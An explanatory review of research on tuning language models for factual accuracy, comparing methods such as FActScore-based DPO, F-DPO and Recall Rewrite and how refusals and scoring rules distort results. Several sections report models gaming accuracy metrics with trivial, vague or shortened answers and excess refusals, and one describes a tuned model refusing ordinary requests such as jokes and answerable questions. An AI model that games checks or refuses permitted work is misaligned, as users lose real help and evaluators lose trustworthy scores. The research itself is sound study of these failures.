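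The formula uses only which answer won, so a pair that scored 95% and 40% counts the same as a pair that scored 81% and 80%. Coverage doesn't count either, so a biography with three claims, all correct, beats one with nineteen correct claims and one error. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that more accurate answers tend to be shorter, because they leave out false statements, and that DPO can exploit this by making answers much shorter. A rise in precision alone would not show whether that had happened.

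### More right claims and fewer wrong ones

Tian and colleagues therefore counted right and wrong claims separately, using FActScore's procedure. They tested the models on 59 people and 50 medical conditions kept out of the training data. In medical answers, a correct claim counted only if GPT-3.5 also judged it relevant to the question.

| Model | Biographies: right | Wrong | Precision | Medical: right | Wrong | Precision |
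|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT (starting model) | 13.78 | 12.16 | 56.8% | 10.75 | 6.31 | 63.0% |
| Llama-1, FActScore-based tuning | 14.81 | 3.75 | 81.2% | 10.88 | 4.50 | 70.7% |
| Llama-1, confidence-based tuning | 10.59 | 2.94 | 78.3% | 12.31 | 6.88 | 64.2% |
| Llama-2, SFT (starting model) | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2, FActScore-based tuning | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
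| Llama-2, confidence-based tuning | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |

(The precision figures are the paper's. In most rows they equal right claims divided by all claims, but for the first two Llama-1 biography rows the counts give 53% and 80%.)

After FActScore-based tuning, Llama-1 wrote biographies with about one more correct claim and eight fewer wrong ones. Tian and colleagues call a gain on both counts a strict improvement. A model can't achieve this just by changing how much it writes, because writing less would lose correct claims and writing more would add errors.

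Confidence-based tuning reduced Llama-1's errors even further, to 2.94 per biography, but it also removed about three correct claims from each, so it was not a strict improvement. It wasn't one in Llama-1's medical answers either, because it added about half a wrong claim per answer along with about one and a half correct ones. The criterion for strict improvement doesn't set how many correct claims offset one error.

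A strict improvement can still be small. Llama-1's medical answers gained only 0.13 correct claims from FActScore-based tuning, and with 59 people in the test, even a gain of one correct claim per biography could be due to chance. The large drop in errors is much less likely to be due to chance.

The starting models may also have been worse than necessary, because their SFT stage trained them on all the sampled answers, including the bad ones. All of those answers came from Llama-1, so the Llama-2 starting model was trained to imitate an older model's mistakes, and some of its later improvement may be recovery from that.

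### Llama-2-Chat and the headline figure

The study also tested Llama-2-Chat, which Meta tuned on human preferences. Its biographies averaged 19.03 right claims and 6.41 wrong ones, a precision of 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for the SFT model built on the same base. But the chat model also made more errors per biography (6.41 against 5.19) because it wrote about eight more claims, most of them correct. As with the invented list of novels, which model is better depends on how the answers will be used.

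The paper's best-known result, a 58% reduction in the error rate for biographies and 40% for medical answers, also uses Llama-2-Chat as the "before" model. The model with the lower error rates was tuned from the SFT model, not from Llama-2-Chat, so the figures compare two models with different training histories.

FActScore-based tuning produced smaller gains when applied to Llama-2-Chat. Errors per biography fell from 6.41 to 4.06 and correct claims rose slightly, which cut the error rate by a third. For medical answers, the paper reports a rise in precision from 63.6% to 68.2%, but its counts of right and wrong claims imply a rise to only 64.1%. For a developer who already has a chat model, these results are a better guide than the headline figures.

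### Training and testing on the same metric

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the test. If its checker wrongly accepts certain kinds of statement, the tuning may have taught the model to write more of them, and the test would count them as correct. They therefore hired people to check answers from the Llama-1 models against the relevant Wikipedia article and count the facts and errors.

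| Task | Counted by | Precision before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
| Medical answers | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
| Medical answers | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

For biographies, FActScore scored both models too high by a similar amount, so its estimate of the gain was about right. For medical answers, it overstated the gain by almost ten points, mainly because it scored the starting model too low. Perhaps the checker rejects some true medical statements, and the model learned during tuning to avoid that kind of statement. The improvement was still large when humans checked the claims. But these figures measure only precision, so they don't confirm that the number of correct claims went up.

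Confidence-based tuning provides another check because it chooses training pairs without using FActScore. It raised the precision of Llama-1's biographies by more than 20 points, so most of the gain there does not depend on learning the quirks of FActScore's checker. In Llama-1's medical answers, confidence-based tuning gained about one point, compared with almost 8 for FActScore-based tuning.

Neither check can detect a model that fills its answers with obvious or repeated facts. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this, using biographies full of trivial statements. Mistral 7B's FActScore for biographies rose from 54.0% to 83.0% after the training. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after the same training. People counting facts would also have marked these statements correct, because they are true.

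Their remedy is to filter the claims before checking them. The program gives little or no weight to claims that would be true of almost anyone, such as "he is a person". If one claim implies another, it keeps only one of them. After filtering, the trivial biographies from Mistral scored 36.2% and those from GPT-2 under 1%, while the ordinary ones still scored 49.6%.

This shows that a model can raise its FActScore in this way, but not that Tian and colleagues' models did. One of their sample biographies contains some repetition. Before tuning, Llama-1's biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig included two false claims, that she had attended the San Francisco Art Institute and that she had received a Tony nomination for directing. The tuned version drops these claims and adds her correct birth year, but it mentions the films *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice in five sentences. It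 also says she was nominated for an Oscar for acting in *Lady Bird*, which she wrote and directed but did not act in.

### Putting coverage into the target

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, make the same criticism of precision, since a model could score very high by writing only the statement it is surest of. They trained on F1@K instead, with K set to 100, using a method related to DPO that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. They also labelled individual sentences.

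SFT raised the small model Gemma 2B's F1@100 from 61.7 to 86.5. Nearly all of the gain came from longer answers, as the average answer grew from 67 claims to 135 while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 15 wrong claims per answer before tuning and 28 after. By Tian and colleagues' criterion this is not a strict improvement, although the model roughly doubled its correct claims.

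Huang and Chen also tuned the model on general preference data alone, with none about accuracy. F1@100 still rose to 68.9, but precision fell to 69.9%.

### Teaching a model with its own answers

Models can also be tuned for accuracy without preference pairs. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to study what the training answers should contain. They compared Wikipedia text with the model's own answers with doubtful claims removed.

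They removed these claims in two ways. In one version, a small fact-checking model called MiniCheck kept only claims that the Wikipedia article supported. In the other, they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether each claim was true. They had trained the probe on MiniCheck's verdicts about other subjects. A language model then joined the surviving claims into a paragraph. If none survived, the training answer became a refusal.

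MiniCheck also scored the test, which for biographies covered 932 people. These are the results for Mistral 7B Instruct:

| Training data | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own answers, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
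| Own answers, claims that the probe accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own answers worked better than training on Wikipedia. Filtering claims with the probe also worked better than checking them against Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia supported only about 86% of the claims the probe let through. Newman and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia contains facts the model doesn't know, which would fit Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. In this experiment, a few false but familiar claims in the training data did less harm than true but unfamiliar ones.

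Tuning on claims kept at random achieved half of the best result's gain over the starting model. The researchers had cut all the training texts to a similar length to compare the methods fairly, which taught every tuned model to write briefly. Much of the gain therefore came from shorter answers, and perhaps from refusals, rather than from selecting true claims. For medical terms, random selection accounted for only about a fifth of the gain.

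The averages imply that the starting model's biographies had about 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones, while the best tuned model's had about 8 supported claims and 2 or 3 unsupported ones. The tuned model made far fewer errors, but it also lost more than half of the correct content, even before counting the people it refused to write about.

Some of what remained was also vague. Two annotators rated 100 of the best model's biographies for detail, ignoring accuracy, and gave full marks to 37%. The full text of one biography that scored zero is "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." A checker can hardly fault this sentence. The probe seems to encourage such writing, because the claims that only the probe accepted were shorter and plainer than those that only MiniCheck accepted. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, the probe kept the claim that he died, and MiniCheck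 kept the claim that he became a professor at Halle.

MiniCheck agreed with human labels on 83% of about 3,000 claims, close to GPT-4o's 84%. But its scores can't be compared directly with those of Tian and colleagues. Both studies tested Llama-2-Chat without further tuning, and its precision was 74.8% on biographies in Tian and colleagues' study but 31.6% in the later study by Newman and colleagues. That 43-point difference is larger than most of the gains either study reports from tuning. Tian and colleagues asked for short biographies of well-known people, whereas Newman and colleagues drew their subjects more widely from Wikipedia and got answers of 78 claims on average.

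### Correcting preference data that rewards false answers

Many developers tune on general preference data that includes pairs where the preferred answer is less accurate than the rejected one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a fix called F-DPO in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. GPT-4o-mini first labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. The researchers also added answers with deliberate errors, for a total of 45,000 pairs.

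F-DPO then changes the loss for pairs in which only the preferred answer is factual, by subtracting a constant, usually 100, from the bracket in the DPO formula. In ordinary DPO, a pair affects training less and less once the model clearly favours the better answer. With the subtraction, the model has to favour that answer far more strongly before this happens, so these pairs have more influence on training.

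The researchers started from seven models that already followed instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10, and answers that scored below 5 counted as hallucinations.

| Model | Starting model | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
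| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five models, and the same judge gave all five higher scores for helpfulness. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO every time, though it left Gemma 2 2B slightly worse than it started. Swapping the mislabelled pairs without changing the loss lowered ordinary DPO's hallucination rate on Qwen2 7B from 23.8% to 17.6%, which supports the idea that bad labels cause part of the harm.

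The effect of ordinary DPO on Llama 3.2 1B depended on the prompts. It lowered the model's hallucination rate on the held-out prompts, but on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval it raised the rate from 11.0% to 15.0%, or by about 32 answers. F-DPO lowered the AlpacaEval rate to 9.0%. The other six models stayed within two points of their starting rates on AlpacaEval. Qwen3 8B, which improved most on the held-out prompts, rose from 1.7% to 3.0% there with F-DPO.

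Using one judge for both the training labels and the test is riskier here than in Tian and colleagues' study, because GPT-4o-mini had no reference text and gave each whole answer one score. Its scores correlated with human ratings on a sample (r = 0.8), but the paper's examples suggest that it was judging more than facts. When a user asked for help hiding a divorce settlement from lawyers and the authorities, the model tuned with ordinary DPO complied and got 1 out of 10 for factuality, with the explanation that its answer promoted illegal behaviour. Some of the fall in "hallucination" may therefore be a fall in compliance with harmful requests.

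A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA avoids this problem because it has fixed answers and no judge. On this version, Qwen2.5 14B scored 50.0% originally, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This is better evidence that F-DPO improved accuracy, although the test measures whether a model can recognise common misconceptions, not whether it writes accurate answers of its own.

### What a preference test would have favoured

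Tian and colleagues noticed that their tuned models wrote simpler, more direct sentences. GPT-4 rated the FActScore-tuned model's answer as less conversational than the SFT model's in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2. In a sample biography of the businessman Mukesh Ambani, tuning corrected his birthplace from Mumbai to Aden in Yemen, but the new text gives his net worth before his date of birth. A reader who didn't know where he was born could easily prefer the earlier version, which covers his life in order.

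The researchers did not test which answers people preferred. A later attempt to repeat Lin and colleagues' FLAME, which applies a similar method to general instructions, suggests that tuning for accuracy can substantially reduce how often a model's answers are preferred. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained FLAME's models and got a FActScore of 54.2% for biographies, higher than the published 47.9%. But the retrained FLAME model won only 37.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons with a conventionally tuned model, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. Amatya, Setty and colleagues had to replace the original judge and reward models, which may account for some of the difference.

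### Five later methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods, including FLAME and Huang and Chen's but not Tian and colleagues', and could not fully reproduce any of them. Huang and Chen's published model improved on its starting point by 2.7 points of F1@100. The original paper had reported a gain of 24.8 points with general preference data included in the training. Amatya and colleagues also retrained a version without that data, and it lost 2.6 points.

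They then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored the results with VeriScore. FLAME's biographies had 10.6 supported claims and 12.9 unsupported ones, compared with 12.0 and 15.6 for the starting model. Both counts fell, and precision did not change significantly. No method substantially improved accuracy on either long or short answers.

This comparison does not overturn the earlier results. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, often for less time than the original researchers had, and they changed only a small set of added parameters. They also started from a model that its developers had already tuned extensively, and Tian and colleagues had found smaller gains when they started with a chat model. But the comparison does show how much the scores depend on the source used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against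 Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote full-length answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

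## When the tuned model refuses more often: how refusals change the score

Newman and colleagues' best tuned model refused to write 29% of the requested biographies, while the starting model refused about 1%. A scorer can leave refusals out, count them as perfect answers, or count them as worthless. When tuning makes a model refuse much more often, this choice can change whether the tuning seems to have helped. Becker and colleagues published enough detail to calculate the result under all three rules.

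### Removing claims the model cannot recall

Becker and colleagues trained on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Standard SFT trains the base model, here Qwen3 4B, on the unchanged answers. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, edits the answers first so that tuning does not push the model to state facts it never learned.

GPT-5 mini splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about every claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it replaces the answer with "I cannot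 answer as I have insufficient information."

One training answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers put the figure at 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewriter cut the claim even though it was true. Another user asked which song some lyrics came from. The training answer correctly named "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model named a U2 song all ten times, so the rewriter replaced the whole answer with a refusal.

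The procedure removed 21% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 training answers into refusals. It also removed some claims by mistake. The base model gave the right year for Warsaw becoming the Polish capital in nine answers out of ten, but the procedure removed the claim about the year because three of the answers named the wrong city.

### Rescoring 500 biographies

Becker and colleagues asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They also tested three other ways of preparing the training answers:

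- FLAME, Lin and colleagues' method, replaces the answers to factual prompts with the base model's own.
- Evidence Rewrite does the same, but removes claims that Wikipedia does not support.
- UNITcut keeps the original answers but removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability.

| Training method | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
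| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

(The unsupported counts follow from the two columns on either side of them. The checker's third verdict, "not known", does not enter any of the figures.)

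FActScore more than doubled, from 34.1 to 76.4, but the number of correct claims fell by half. The score is an average over the 500 prompts, and Becker and colleagues give every refusal 100%. The 252 refusals therefore contribute 252/500 × 100 = 50.4 points. The other 248 prompts contribute the remaining 26.0, which means their average score is 26.0 × 500/248, or about 52%. (The 56.2% in the table is slightly higher because it pools all the claims, which gives longer answers more weight.)

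The same arithmetic gives the score under the other two rules:

| Score for a refusal | Standard SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| Left out | 33.6 | 52.4 |
| 0% | 33.3 | 26.0 |

Recall Rewrite's score rises by 42 points, rises by 19 or falls by 7, depending on the rule for scoring refusals. Min and colleagues' original FActScore excludes refusals. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their higher score reflects more conservative responses rather than an improvement at equal coverage.

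Refusals affect the scores much less on WildHalu, the other set of 500 prompts, which covers topics such as computing, finance and geography. Recall Rewrite refused only 55 of these and scored 84.1, compared with 74.4 for standard SFT. Excluding refusals, the scores would be about 82 and 74.

Some papers count a refusal as zero. *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore, which gives 0 to any answer without a supported claim. Training Qwen3 4B to abstain lowered its average score over five tests from 60.6 to 37.9. Even the precision part of the score fell, from 55.1% to 40.4%, presumably because refusals count as zero there too. A reader who compared only the headline scores might conclude that teaching a model to refuse greatly improved results in one study and badly hurt them in the other.

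### Who the model refused to write about

Recall Rewrite mostly refused to answer about people whom Standard SFT got mostly wrong. Standard SFT had answered for 248 of the 252 people Recall Rewrite refused, and for 224 of those 248, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. Refusing was clearly better for the reader than giving answers like the one about Maja Jager, a Danish archer. Standard SFT described her as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show and competed in Eurovision, making one true claim and 21 false ones.

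This also means that the two models' precision figures describe different people. Both models answered for 248 people, and Becker and colleagues give the average number of claims for this group:

| People | Model | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by Recall Rewrite | Standard SFT | about 5.7 | about 20.7 | 22% |
| Answered by both | Standard SFT | 14.7 | 15.6 | 49% |
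| Answered by both | Recall Rewrite | 10.3 | 8.0 | 56% |

(The first row is what remains of standard SFT's totals after subtracting the second.)

Leaving out the people whom the other model refused raises Standard SFT's precision from 36% to 49%. The rest of the increase, from 49% to 56%, comes from differences in the answers. Refusals also account for nearly three quarters of the 7,000 false claims that Recall Rewrite avoided. It avoided the rest by giving shorter answers with fewer errors.

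Comparing only the prompts that both models answered therefore removes one distortion but introduces another. The tuned model's refusals help determine which prompts count, leaving the people it can write about most accurately. The comparison doesn't reward it for refusing to invent a life for Maja Jager, or penalize it for refusing to write about Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the Brazilian president, for whom standard SFT had produced 39 true claims and 13 false ones. A model that refused all but ten easy prompts could score extremely well. The set of shared prompts also changes with each pair of models, so results from different pairs can't be compared.

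### FLAME's original result and the repeat

FLAME did no better than standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in Becker and colleagues' test, although Lin and colleagues had reported a clear improvement. Before developing FLAME, they ran a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, whose biographies scored 55.4 when it could look up documents and 39.1 when it could not. After SFT on the document-based biographies, the model scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 after SFT on its own unaided biographies. Preference tuning that marked the document-based biographies as better did far more damage, raising false claims to about 35 per biography.

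For the full method, Lin and colleagues used Llama 2 70B. The SFT stage keeps the human answers to prompts such as requests for stories, but for factual prompts it uses ten answers sampled from the base model. The second stage is DPO with two kinds of pairs. One kind ranks answers by how well they follow the instruction, and the other by the share of their claims that documents support. On 183 biographies, the results were:

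| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| FLAME, SFT stage only | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

The complete version of FLAME made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than the standard pipeline. But it still made twice as many wrong claims as the base model, so it reduced the harm from tuning without making the model more precise than it was before.

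Becker and colleagues repeated only the SFT stage and found a change from 34.1 to 33.4, while the original study found a change from 44.7 to 49.5. They took prompts from the same source but used a model less than a tenth the size, a different set of biographies and a different automatic checker. They also describe sampling one answer per prompt instead of ten.

Model size could plausibly explain the different result. A small model gets more facts wrong, so training it on its own answers teaches it to repeat more mistakes. Evidence Rewrite supports this explanation, since removing unsupported claims from those answers raised the score to 39.9. But the original gain was under five points, and Lin and colleagues had already found only a small benefit from training on the model's own biographies in their 7-billion-parameter pilot. Amatya and colleagues' retrained FLAME also scored higher than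 the published version, so the evidence is mixed.

### What taught the model to refuse

Recall Rewrite removes unknown claims and adds refusals. To separate the effects of these two changes, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the 302 refusals the same and varied only the share of known claims in the other 1,777 training answers.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share supported | FActScore | FActScore without refusals |
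|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 | 47 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 | 37 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 | 38 |

All three models were trained on the same refusals, but one later refused to answer about 214 people and another about only 4. When the other training answers contained many facts the model had not already learned, gaps in its knowledge no longer led it to refuse. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they used "I don't know" as the answer to random questions.

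Models trained on 50% and 0% known claims scored almost the same, so the benefit appeared only when every claim was known. Even the model trained on unknown claims did better than standard SFT, 38.4 to 34.1, which suggests that something besides knowledge, such as its shorter training answers, affected the scores. The researchers could not hold length constant, and they ran the experiment on one base model and one dataset.

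The number of refusals in training also matters. With the same filter but only 100 training refusals instead of 302, Recall Rewrite refused to write about 66 people, and its FActScore was 49.7 instead of 76.4. This version made about 3,800 unsupported claims, more than the main version's 2,000 but far fewer than standard SFT's 9,000. It wrote about most of the people the main version refused, but kept its answers short, with about 7 supported and 9 unsupported claims each. FActScore rewards refusing much more than leaving out doubtful details.

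### Refusing questions it could have answered

A request for a real person's biography always has an answer, so it can't test whether a model recognises an unanswerable question. UnknownBench tests this with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions have a false premise, some are about an invented concept, and others are ordinary questions with a noun replaced by a made-up word.

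Becker and colleagues report precision (the share of refusals that were justified) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused). Because the two halves are the same size, these also determine how many answerable questions it refused:

| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable refused: standard SFT | Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused: standard SFT | Recall Rewrite |
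|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Made-up noun | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite caught more of the unanswerable questions but made about twice as many false refusals. In the last group, it refused almost half of the questions that had an answer. Becker and colleagues emphasise its higher F1, which combines precision and recall. Unlike F1, accuracy also gives credit for answering answerable questions. It fell from 72.6% to 70.8% on false premises and rose by 3 to 4 points on the other two types.

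The model also refused tasks that required no facts. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, it declined 30 of 541 prompts. Most of these asked for creative writing, such as a joke about someone who works for the US tax authority. The rewriter had put similar refusals into the training data, including one in reply to "Tell me a funny joke!" In seven training examples, it wrote a refusal even though it had removed no claims. These false refusals come from a fault in the rewriting step, which the researchers think they could fix by forbidding refusals when no claim has been removed.

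### OLMo 3 after each stage of tuning

OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of tuning, so outsiders can see when refusals appear. The 7-billion-parameter version went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. These are Becker and colleagues' results for the 500 biographies:

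| After | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore | FActScore without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 34.7 | 34 |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 66.3 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 72.4 | 49 |

DPO increased the total number of supported claims even though the model refused to write biographies of two people in five. The biographies it did write were much longer, with about 17 supported claims each instead of 9. Each still had about 21 unsupported claims, so the total number of unsupported claims fell because the model wrote fewer biographies. Reinforcement learning then reduced the unsupported claims per biography to about 17.

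On WildHalu, DPO raised FActScore from 75.6 to 76.5, but refusals account for the whole increase. The average score on prompts the model answered was 75.3 both before and after DPO, and the number of unsupported claims rose from about 2,000 to 2,300.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many short-answer tests give a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is one reason hallucination persists after tuning. A version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

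A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it only once in training can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the base model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. Tuning could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know" instead.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this does not fully succeed because developers tune models to do well on tests. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. "I don't know" always earns zero, so guessing never scores lower. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they think admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

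In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, teaching the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it didn't know cut its wrong answers from about 57% of the test to 22%. If the test counted only accuracy, though, the model would still score 7 points lower than the usual model.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then pays off when

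p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. Some school examinations have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The researchers want the threshold in the instructions so that a model can adapt to it, and they want existing benchmarks to adopt it. A separate hallucination test would have little influence, they argue, if all the others continued to reward guessing.

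### Objections and complications

Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much benchmark grading affects what models learn. OLMo 3's refusals rose from 9 to 229 during its later tuning, so post-training does not always push a model toward guessing. This doesn't refute their argument, since developers may also reward refusals deliberately, but it means that benchmarks are not the only influence on whether a model guesses.

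*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the criticism of right-or-wrong grading and extends it to preference tuning, because a reward model can learn people's preference for confident answers. But it treats some baseline rate of hallucination as unavoidable and argues that bad incentives raise it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, instead calls hallucinations avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, but nobody would use it, so both claims can be right depending on how much one expects the model to answer.

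*Only Say What You Know* argues against refusing whole answers. A biography may contain ten facts the model knows and three it doesn't, and a refusal loses the ten as well as the three. Its method trains models to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer from the reliable steps. For Qwen3 4B, this raised precision from 55.1% to 64.1%, while VeriScore's measure of coverage fell from 75.0% to 68.7%. The combined score rose from 60.6 to 63.2, while the version trained to abstain scored 37.9. That gap would be smaller under a more lenient rule, because VeriScore gives refusals zero, but the method did keep most of the correct content.

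Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, which sorts responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", would count a biography with one false detail as an error. They suggest that measuring degrees of hallucination would suit long answers better.

### Penalties applied to the biographies

One way to do that is to apply the penalty to each claim. A supported claim earns one point, an unsupported one costs a fixed amount, and a refusal earns nothing. For Becker and colleagues' 500 biographies, the approximate totals would be:

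| Cost of an unsupported claim | Standard SFT | UNITcut | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 | −3,900 | −1,100 | 600 |

The best method depends on how much harm a false claim does. UNITcut scores 33 points below Recall Rewrite on FActScore when refusals count as 100%, but it kept almost all of standard SFT's correct claims and removed nearly 3,000 unsupported ones. It would be the best of the three for someone who plans to check what they read. Recall Rewrite becomes the better choice once a false claim does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good.

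No single penalty suits every use, which is a good reason to publish the number of correct claims, wrong claims and refusals and let readers apply their own penalty. For short questions, researchers can report right answers, wrong answers and refusals. A single score with a penalty is still useful for ranking models, provided the researchers fix the penalty before they see the results.

### Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate"

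A widely quoted measure uses a different denominator. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and reports

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions on its test correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Since each model failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. The paper also ranks models by an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and at launch only three leading models scored above zero.

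A model can also know less and still have a low hallucination rate, as *AA-Omniscience* reports for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so GPT-5's rate of 81% does not mean that 81% of its answers were false.

For the same reason, the rate can mislead in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 300 wrong and declines 300. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 300 of the 600 questions it didn't answer correctly. If tuning teaches it to answer 100 of the declined questions correctly and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 300/500, or 60%, although the model makes no more errors.

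## Reinforcement learning for accurate long answers: correct but irrelevant facts

A model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer or by writing true statements that nobody asked for. Such statements raise its score if training rewards only the number or share of supported claims. The problem is worse with reinforcement learning than with DPO, because reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training and the model can keep finding new ways to raise its score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, compared several reward functions for long answers and showed how this happens.

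### A reward with three parts

The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They first used SFT on about 3,000 prompts to teach it to reason before answering. For each prompt, the model wrote ten answers, and the most precise one became the training answer. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more prompts. The model wrote four answers to each, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

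VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for this kind of training. By running its steps in parallel, the researchers cut that to under five seconds. They then calculated

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail, with each extra claim adding less than the one before. The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. W is 1 if the starting model judges the answer better than its own answer to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

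The researchers tested the models on six sets of prompts:

- LongFact: 250 questions about particular objects
- FAVA: 141 requests for information
- AlpacaFact: 241 factual instructions from users
- Biography: 183 requests for biographies
- FactBench-Hard: 532 difficult prompts from real chatbot conversations
- Factory-Hard: difficult questions that people had checked

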